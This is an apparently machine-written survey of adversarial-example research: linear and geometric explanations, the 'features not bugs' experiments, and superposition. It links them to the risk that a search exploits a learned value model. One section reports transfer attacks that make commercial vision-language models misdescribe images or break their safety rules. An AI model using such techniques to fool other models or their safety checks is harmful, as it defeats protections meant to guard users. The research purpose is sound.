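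Broad regions would also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, changing an image in one direction will cause errors in all of them. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging twelve networks gave little protection, since the group still misclassified 87.9% of images optimized against just one member. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture cites a later test with five ImageNet networks, in which each network classified at most 6% of images correctly when they were optimized against the other four. Those changes were about ten times as large as the ones that first fooled AlexNet.

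### What the linear account leaves unexplained

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. It found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear regions of a piecewise linear network, and concluded that this falsifies the explanation. The result does rule out the strict version, in which one weighted sum describes the network along the whole path. But a function can cross many linear regions and still bend very little overall, and the nearly straight lines that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted suggest that this often happens.

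The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see, which is what most needs explaining. It shows only that 150,528 small weights can add up to a large effect. One proposal is that these patterns do predict the label, and another is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere. Linearity also doesn't make the failure inevitable for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small changes, which a linear classifier can't. However, the ordinary training objective doesn't require one. The one generative model they tested was also vulnerable, and got 97.5% of the altered digits wrong.

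The account predicts that larger images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and attacked many kinds of network at each. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that gap also narrowed at higher resolutions.

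Several theories derive the same trend from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, without using the networks' weights. They assume that the images in each category spread widely through the space of possible images. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that categories of real photographs occupy a share of that space that shrinks rapidly as resolution grows. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes mainly from geometry and data or from the design of the networks.

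### Errors that ten million samples miss

The geometric argument is easiest to follow when the true concept is known exactly. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled "Adversarial Spheres", therefore uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

They trained a deep network on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no mistakes. They then ran a gradient search that started from a random point and stayed on that point's sphere, so every point it visited was as natural as the test data. The search did find errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

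A simpler network, the one whose boundary is an ellipsoid, shows how this can happen. For a suitably rotated point z, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and answers "outer" if the result is positive. It is right everywhere only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1, and after a million training points most of the 500 did not. Yet by Gilmer and colleagues' estimates, the network misclassified at most about one point in 100 billion. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the sum comes out close to the average α, and values that are too high offset values that are too low. A search can put all the length on one axis. If that axis has an α of 1.1, the point at distance 1 along it scores 0.1, and the network wrongly calls it "outer".

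This strongly supports premise 2, at least for finding divergence. No practical random test would reveal one error in 100 billion, but gradient ascent finds such errors easily. More training of the same kind need not remove them. When Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from values that were all correct, further training kept lowering the average loss, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the loss, and the network could gain some of that confidence by getting a few rare points wrong.

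They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million allows 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance to them. The trained networks came close to this limit.

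The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the ellipsoid network trained on 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, based on distances between points, that makes almost no errors on these spheres even under attack and needs only a modest amount of data. The geometry of real images also seems to constrain errors less than that of the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but lies 6.59 away from them on average. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone didn't force them to be that close.

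Searching for errors also differs from searching for the highest score. In the ellipsoid network, moving any point on the inner sphere straight out to the outer one multiplies its weighted sum by 1.69, the square of 1.3. The highest sum on the two spheres therefore always belongs to a point on the outer sphere, however wrong the α values are, and an optimizer searching the spheres for that sum would find a real outer point. Here the learned concept differs from the true one but does not fail under optimization. The deep network was less reliable, because it confidently classified some points more than 2 from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere. A search that was not restricted to the two spheres might end at such a point.

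### Beside the data instead of far from it

Adversarial examples show that networks don't fail only on images unlike those in training. A photograph changed by two brightness steps is closer to a training image than most new photographs are, so distance from the training data can't be why a network fails on it. That distance could still explain why networks fail on fooling images.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) offer a more careful version. Natural images may fill only a thin surface within the space of all images, with a great many directions leading off it. A network could then classify points on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it. This may well describe photographs, but the search on the spheres found errors without leaving the surface.

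Goodfellow and colleagues trace both failures to linearity, because a weighted sum grows more extreme the further an input lies from the data. A network they trained on digits assigned some digit more than 50% confidence for 98% of 10,000 images of random noise. A radial basis function network did so for none. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step from noise made the network output a chosen category 75% of the time on average. They infer that the elaborate patterns in Nguyen and colleagues' images came from how the search generated them, and that such patterns aren't needed to fool a network.

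*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* contrasts two experiments. Szegedy and colleagues made the smallest change to an image that alters its label, while Nguyen and colleagues made huge changes that leave the label the same. Together, the experiments show that a network can be too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others. The notes' conclusion that people's category boundaries are nothing like those of networks goes too far, since many fooling images contain real features of the category.

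If an AI is guided by a learned concept of value, a bad but ordinary outcome could outscore good ones because some trivial detail has been arranged to raise its score, just as a slightly altered photograph can get the label "ostrich" with no ostrich in it. Keeping the AI's search close to familiar outcomes would not rule this out. An imperceptible change that inflates the score of a good outcome does little harm, since the outcome is still good. Goodfellow explains in the 2018 lecture that researchers keep changes to images small so that they can reuse the original image's label without looking at the altered one. He adds that they would test networks on every possible image if they could label them all.

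### Small changes and current models

Vision-language models are far more capable than AlexNet, and outsiders can't compute gradients for the commercial ones. Attacks on them therefore rely on transfer. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered 1,000 photographs so that five openly available networks would represent each one like a different, target picture. They then asked commercial models to describe the results. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged the description similar enough to the same model's description of the target. The budget was 16/255, sixteen times that of the worked example, though the altered photographs still look much like the originals. These are the success rates from August 2026:

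| Model | Best earlier method tested | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report attack success rates of up to 93% on commercial models that they never queried while preparing the images. On six slightly older commercial models, filtering the images first with compression, smoothing and similar treatments lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 68.8%.

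Transfer is not guaranteed, however. Two of the older methods that Jia and colleagues tried succeeded less than 1% of the time on the commercial models. Success also depends heavily on the number of source networks. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), images optimized against three versions of CLIP succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. With only one version, the rates fell to 6% and 23%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest a reason. They found that ten image networks concentrated on different parts of the same picture. Newer models may also be more resistant in some cases. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models when both the picture and its caption had been altered, but the GPT-5.6 results show that this resistance is limited.

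Two groups found that images optimized to make one vision-language model break its safety rules did not work on others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this by distinguishing attacks on a network's inputs from attacks on its internal representations. They trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Pixel changes that fooled some of these networks fooled the others about as often or slightly less often. Changes made directly to one network's internal representations mostly failed on the others.

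Two networks can compute the same function but store it differently, for instance with all their internal directions rotated. If the rotation is random and the networks have H internal dimensions, the share of an attack's effect on one network that carries over to the other is typically √(2/(πH)), or about 2.5% for 1,000 dimensions. In many vision-language models, the language model receives the picture as internal numbers of this kind, not as words. The successful attacks on descriptions target what several independently trained image networks recognize in a picture, which is more widely shared than the internal directions of any one network.

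More reasoning doesn't correct the mistake. In the tests with three versions of CLIP, turning on reasoning changed the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The error probably arises while the model processes the picture, before any reasoning starts. This fits the suggestion, made in reply to Krueger, that such failures come from how networks handle sensory input and not from their concepts. A model that describes an altered photograph of a dog as a ship may still understand both dogs and ships, which weakens the analogy in premise 3. Judging written descriptions of outcomes instead of images would have its own weaknesses, because adversarial text transfers between language models.

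## The "features, not bugs" experiments on mislabelled images

The linear explanation leaves open why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these patterns help predict the label. A network can lower its loss by using a faint texture that usually appears with cats, just as it can by using ears and whiskers. An attack can then change the texture without changing the ears.

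The opposing view is that adversarial examples are bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network that correspond to nothing useful in the data. If so, they might disappear as training methods improve. The two views predict different results when a new network learns from adversarial examples alone, and Ilyas and colleagues ran that experiment. The online journal Distill published six comments on their work in August 2019, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

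### Useful features and robust ones

The definitions cover a task with two categories, such as cat (y = 1) and dog (y = −1). A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the image is. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over natural data. A feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E stands for the average over natural images x and their labels y. If cats and dogs are equally common, this average is the correlation between the feature and the label.

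A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label under attack:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. The minimum runs over every change δ within the perturbation budget, so each image gets the change that damages the feature most. A useful feature is non-robust if no γ of zero or more satisfies this condition. An attacker can then reverse the feature, so that on average it points to the wrong label.

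*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives how an attack affects the simplest features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. If the attack can move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, and natural images have a standard deviation of σ along the feature's direction, the attack lowers the feature's usefulness by ε/σ.

Suppose two patterns each have a correlation of 0.4 with "cat", and the attack budget is 1. Images vary a lot along the first pattern (σ = 10), so its usefulness under attack is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. They vary little along the second (σ = 0.5), so its usefulness falls to 0.4 − 2 = −1.6. Both patterns predict the label equally well on natural images, so the ordinary loss does not distinguish between them and training can use either.

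The definition of useful non-robust features has a gap, which Goh demonstrated on pictures of frogs and trucks. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. The case for useful non-robust features therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

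### Training only on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment starts with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, such as a dog, and picked a new label at random, such as "cat". They changed the image in 100 small gradient steps to make the network classify it as a cat, keeping the total change within an L2 distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, this changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. They stored the result with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog.

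They did this to every image in the training set, trained a new network on only these images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the changes exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network would learn patterns that don't help it recognize real cats, and it would score about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3%, so the changes must have contained something that real cats have too.

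Random labels make the visible shapes useless for predicting the label in training. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the shapes are misleading. Every dog gets the label "frog", every cat gets "deer", and so on through the ten categories. A network that learned from shapes would then classify a new dog as a frog and get almost every test image wrong. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet, whose categories they merged into nine, such as "dog" and "bird". These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

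| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the harder version on CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images. It gave the label paired with the visible shapes in training for only 16.2%. It relied more on the invisible patterns, even though the shapes predicted every training label.

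As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network, one trained on images altered to raise its error. Such small changes seldom alter this network's answers, so changes optimized against it should carry few non-robust features. A new network trained on these images with fixed wrong labels classified 5.8% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label for 65.5%, because this time it had learned from the shapes.

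Nakkiran argues that the 43.7% figure implies a security problem. Someone who could imperceptibly alter every training image, while keeping every label correct, could make the resulting network give a chosen wrong label, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7% of the time. People checking the training data would see only correctly labelled pictures.

The experiment also suggests that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed wrong labels. The better a design then did on ordinary test images, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled normally trained networks of that design.

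### Images with only robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activity just before its logits for a training image, such as a dog. Starting from an unrelated training image, they adjusted the pixels until the image produced nearly the same activity. They labelled the result "dog" and trained a new network on such images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they also rebuilt the images from the features of an ordinary network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images:

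| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The rebuilt images gave a network considerable robustness without any change to the training method, so the data must be part of the cause. The result also held when the new network and the one that supplied the features had different designs. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

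Later tests with stronger attacks found less robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) let the attacks change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and a network trained on rebuilt images got only 12.4% right. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) raised the limit to 8/255. Their network trained on rebuilt images got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

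Looking for the cause, Crawford and colleagues found that most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 also changed the answers of other networks trained on the same rebuilt images. This suggests that the networks had found new non-robust features in images supposed to contain none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features depend on how a network processes the data as well as on the data itself. A developer who cleans the training data but keeps the ordinary training method may therefore gain little protection.

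### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. The method changes an image x of a dog to minimize

L(f, x, cat) + average of L(fᵢ, x, dog).

Here L is the loss, f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design trained from different random starts. Minimizing the sum pushes f towards "cat" while keeping the other ten at "dog".

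With a limit of 8/255 per value, these examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on the non-transferring examples got 2.5% of ordinary test images right and gave the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned almost entirely from the shapes.

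Ordinary attacks with the same limit gave 23.7% and 40.4%. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues' network, this one had learned something from the invisible patterns but more from the shapes. When Nakkiran limited the overall distance instead, as they had, the invisible patterns scored slightly higher, at 33.2% against 27.3%. Whether a network learns more from the invisible patterns or the shapes evidently depends on details of the attack.

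Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data contain no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white with a little random noise in each pixel, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. Black and white pixels differ by 2, and a linear classifier can separate the images even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to change the network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the weakness came from memorizing the wrong labels.

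The errors on concentric spheres described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* are bugs in the same sense, since they don't reflect any useful pattern in the data.

Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's examples and explain that they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They claim that removing the bugs would not solve the problem, because attacks could still use the features.

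Crawford and colleagues estimated how common bugs are. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured the effect on four others that differed only in their random start. In the table, an attack is a bug if it moved the four networks' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two categories. The right-hand column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change a little.

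| Largest change per value | Bugs among successful attacks, ordinary training | Bugs among successful attacks, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network used bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none did at the largest. Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer but did not make the features harder to change. The smallest change per value that altered the features averaged 0.013 for both the ordinary network and the sharpness-aware one, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

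Bugs were also sensitive to harmless edits. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial examples built not to transfer and randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them slightly. The network then labelled 86% of them correctly, but it still mislabelled 95% of ordinary adversarial examples after the same edits.

This way of counting treats any error the networks share as a feature, even if it predicts nothing. However, relabelling experiments support the link between transfer and usefulness. Crawford and colleagues trained networks on randomly relabelled images. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy, while those trained on non-transferring ones reached 11.3%, barely better than guessing.

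### Objections to the relabelling experiment

A small change can make even robust features slightly predictive, which could also explain the result for random labels. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, whose feature rises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose feature rises to −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while the average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1. A new network could learn this small difference and use it to classify ordinary cats and dogs.

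Goh (2019) measured the effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. Trained on the randomly labelled images, it got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right. Guessing would give 10%, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%, and Goh notes that a more complex classifier might find more leakage. With fixed wrong labels, the linear classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, because robust features then point to the wrong category. Leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7%, so that result, though lower than 63.3%, is the better evidence for useful non-robust features.

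Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can learn from unaltered images that another network has mislabelled, and suggested that the new network was copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such copying passes on useful features. Suppose a network classifies a horse on grass as a frog because the background is green. A new network trained on that mistake may learn that green goes with frogs, which is true often enough to help on ordinary photographs, whereas copying useless quirks would not help. The new network also can't be copying individual weights, since the experiment works across different network designs.

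Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer questioned the focus on tiny changes. They showed that networks can learn to classify images using only the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. They wanted researchers to study more kinds of differences between training and use. Engstrom and colleagues agreed. A network that relies on fine detail may fail when a new camera blurs that detail, even without an attack.

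Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested both ideas on five kinds of medical image. Networks trained only on altered, randomly relabelled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 81.6% on a pneumonia task (guessing would give 50%). Leakage may account for some of this accuracy, because the new labels were random. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%. It raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar effects, and improved accuracy on degraded images in four of the five datasets.

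### Whether the patterns count as real features

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They trained new networks on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features, each with one of four objectives. One was to predict the labels. The other three, which don't use labels, were to match two altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, and remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

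On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, whatever the training objective. Images rebuilt from non-robust features did well when the objective was to predict labels, but gave as little as 31% with other objectives. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

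Their result doesn't show that the patterns fail to predict labels. A network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image may never learn a pattern too faint for people to see, because the pattern makes almost no difference to how well the network fills them in. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to networks storing more features than they have dimensions.

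Non-robust features can also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone classified 5,002 of them correctly, and the adversarially trained network alone classified another 2,140 correctly. When the finest detail was removed from those 2,140, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly, so the detail had apparently misled it on those photographs. Any two networks will disagree about some photographs, so non-robust features may not be involved in all 2,140 cases.

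The photographs in this group varied greatly between network designs. When two designs were compared, usually less than 15% of the photographs that misled either ordinary network misled both. Different designs may rely on similar patterns overall, but they mostly misclassify different photographs. Even cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the group's 2,140 photographs and added 873 others.

### Two readings for a learned concept of value

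Suppose a network learns to predict whether people will approve of written plans, and good plans in its training data tend to be well written. Good prose is then a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, although an editor could add or remove it without changing the plan. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because good prose would predict approval in those too. A search for high-scoring plans could find bad plans in excellent prose, and a second network trained on the same ratings might also give them high scores.

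The relabelling experiments support premise 1, that a learned concept can match the human one on natural data and diverge from it elsewhere. They also make premise 3, the analogy between images and values, more plausible. Useful non-robust features can arise in any kind of data where something people don't care about predicts the label, and ratings of plans probably contain many such patterns. The experiments used only images, so they don't show how easily a search could exploit those patterns in text.

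On the more hopeful reading, the learning itself worked, because the network found patterns that predict approval and the loss rewarded nothing else. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss produces one that is accurate but fragile. Adversarial training finds the robust classifier. The designers of a value model could likewise change what they train for, by adding well-written bad plans with low ratings or by penalizing the network when its score changes after an edit that shouldn't matter.

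This requires designers to know which edits shouldn't matter. Image researchers can assume that changing each value by two brightness steps doesn't turn a dog into a cat. Plans have no such simple rule, since changing one word can make a safe plan dangerous. Designers would need to understand a good deal about what people value before they could write the penalty. They might also have to accept lower accuracy on ordinary plans, as happened with the medical images.

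If some of a value model's errors are bugs, designers could try other remedies. Bugs rarely transfer between networks, so designers could train several networks separately and reject any plan whose scores differ widely. Sharpness-aware training might make bugs rarer, and so might more data, which removed the ellipsoid network's errors on the spheres. Cleaner ratings could also help. People make mistakes when they rate plans, and Nakkiran's black and white images show that a network can become fragile by memorizing mistakes, even when the data contain no misleading pattern.

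Comparing networks would not remove the errors they share, so a search that must satisfy all of them could still exploit those errors. Training the networks with different objectives might leave fewer shared errors, since Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between objectives. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, bugs made up a smaller share of successful attacks as the budget grew. Useful but fragile features may therefore be a greater danger than bugs when an AI can change a plan by any amount.

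## Interference between features stored in the same dimensions

Faint but useful patterns in the training data can cause adversarial examples, and so can memorized labelling mistakes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* instead explains them by how a network stores what it has learned. If a network packs many features into few dimensions, the features overlap, and an attacker can raise one of them by slightly changing many others.

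### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a feature, such as "has fur", is a direction in this space, and that an image of a furrier animal lies further along it.

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and networks often have more features than that to represent. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the network ResNet-18 computes logits for 1,000 ImageNet categories from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B selects from more than 128,000 word pieces using 4,096 numbers. Networks can store the extra features as directions that are not at right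 angles, which is called superposition.

Suppose that feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, and that the layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network measures how far h extends along vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j.

The first term is feature j's own activation. The sum is the interference from other features, with each activation weighted by that feature's overlap with j. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions.

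On natural data the interference is usually small, because most features are absent from any one image. If ten other features are fully active, and their overlaps with j are 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the typical total is √10 × 0.1, or about 0.3. A network can learn to ignore values that small. But an attacker could pick 200 unrelated features that each overlap the target by 0.1, and raise each by only 0.05:

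200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0.

The target feature now appears fully present, although its own activation has not changed. Tiny effects add up, as in the linear explanation, but superposition also gives a reason why a network would respond to irrelevant patterns at all.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability after experiments on small artificial networks. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data may not reduce this vulnerability, because superposition can be the best way to store rare features even with unlimited data.

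### Testing the link in both directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis) extended these experiments. It uses a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to recover all 100. The weights give each feature's direction, so superposition can be measured exactly.

Rare features are easier to store in the same dimensions because they seldom occur together. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. The networks stored more features per dimension when the features were rarer. Gorton and Lewis then changed each input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, in the direction that most increased the network's error. Vulnerability to these changes rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed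 pairs pointing in opposite directions.

In the reverse test, adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

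In a real network, ResNet18, the evidence shows only how superposition changes when robustness is changed, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to change superposition there directly. Gorton and Lewis compared versions trained against attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large learned collection. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder could rebuild its activations, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This measure is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild, however much the features overlapped.

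Attacks also activated extra features in the autoencoders. In the last stage of ResNet18, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and counted features by how evenly a layer's activity was spread among them. Four equally active features count as four, while one with 97% of the activity and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. Adversarial training increased the count up to twofold on easy tasks with two categories, but cut it by up to 60% with ten categories. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold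 in late ones.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that large networks with easy tasks can become robust by adding features, while small networks with hard tasks have to drop some. ImageNet's 1,000 categories make a hard task, which might explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only a reduction. A network can gain robustness while its superposition increases, so the number of features per dimension can't be the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability.

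### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues studied how features are arranged rather than how many there are. In their artificial task, each input gives the amount of evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after any change to the input, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer did not.

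The network multiplies the input by a matrix W to compress it into a few numbers, and then reads each class's logit along a direction w. Suppose an attacker wants to turn the source class s into the target class t. Changing the input by δ moves the compressed numbers by Wδ, so t gains on s by

(w_t − w_s) · Wδ.

For a δ of fixed length, this gain is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(w_t − w_s), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. After training, the evidence for a class enters the compressed space along nearly the same direction that its logit is read from. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

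w_i · (w_t − w_s).

For example, suppose three classes are stored in two dimensions, with the source at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1). If the third class is at (0.71, 0.71), the formula gives 0, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for it. If the third class is at (0.71, −0.71), the formula gives −1.41, compared with −1 for the source and 1 for the target. The attack then changes the evidence for the third class the most, even though that class seems unrelated to the attack.

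Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity to the predicted direction was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A perfect match would score 1, and a random direction about 0. In a network made only of weighted sums, the predicted direction is the gradient of the gap between the two logits, so the close match is less impressive. A search that used the network's scores but no gradients reached a similarity of 0.55 with 90 classes.

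Removing the superposition is a more informative test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack was 87.2% for ten classes and 33.5% for twenty.

The arrangement also determined how well attacks transferred. When the evidence for each class varied independently, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when classes tended to occur in pairs. In a third dataset, the classes formed a circle and neighbours often occurred together. Networks trained on it all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating a whole arrangement doesn't affect transfer, because the overlaps stay the same. This fits the earlier finding that changes to pixels transfer between networks even when changes to internal representations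 don't.

### Overlaps in image classifiers

Photographs are a harder test, since many non-linear layers lie between the pixels and the logits. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16, with a narrow layer just before the logits. From the overlaps between classes in that layer, they predicted how an attack would affect every class other than the source and the target. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised "ship" and lowered "horse", as the overlaps predicted. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255:

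| Dimensions for the ten classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

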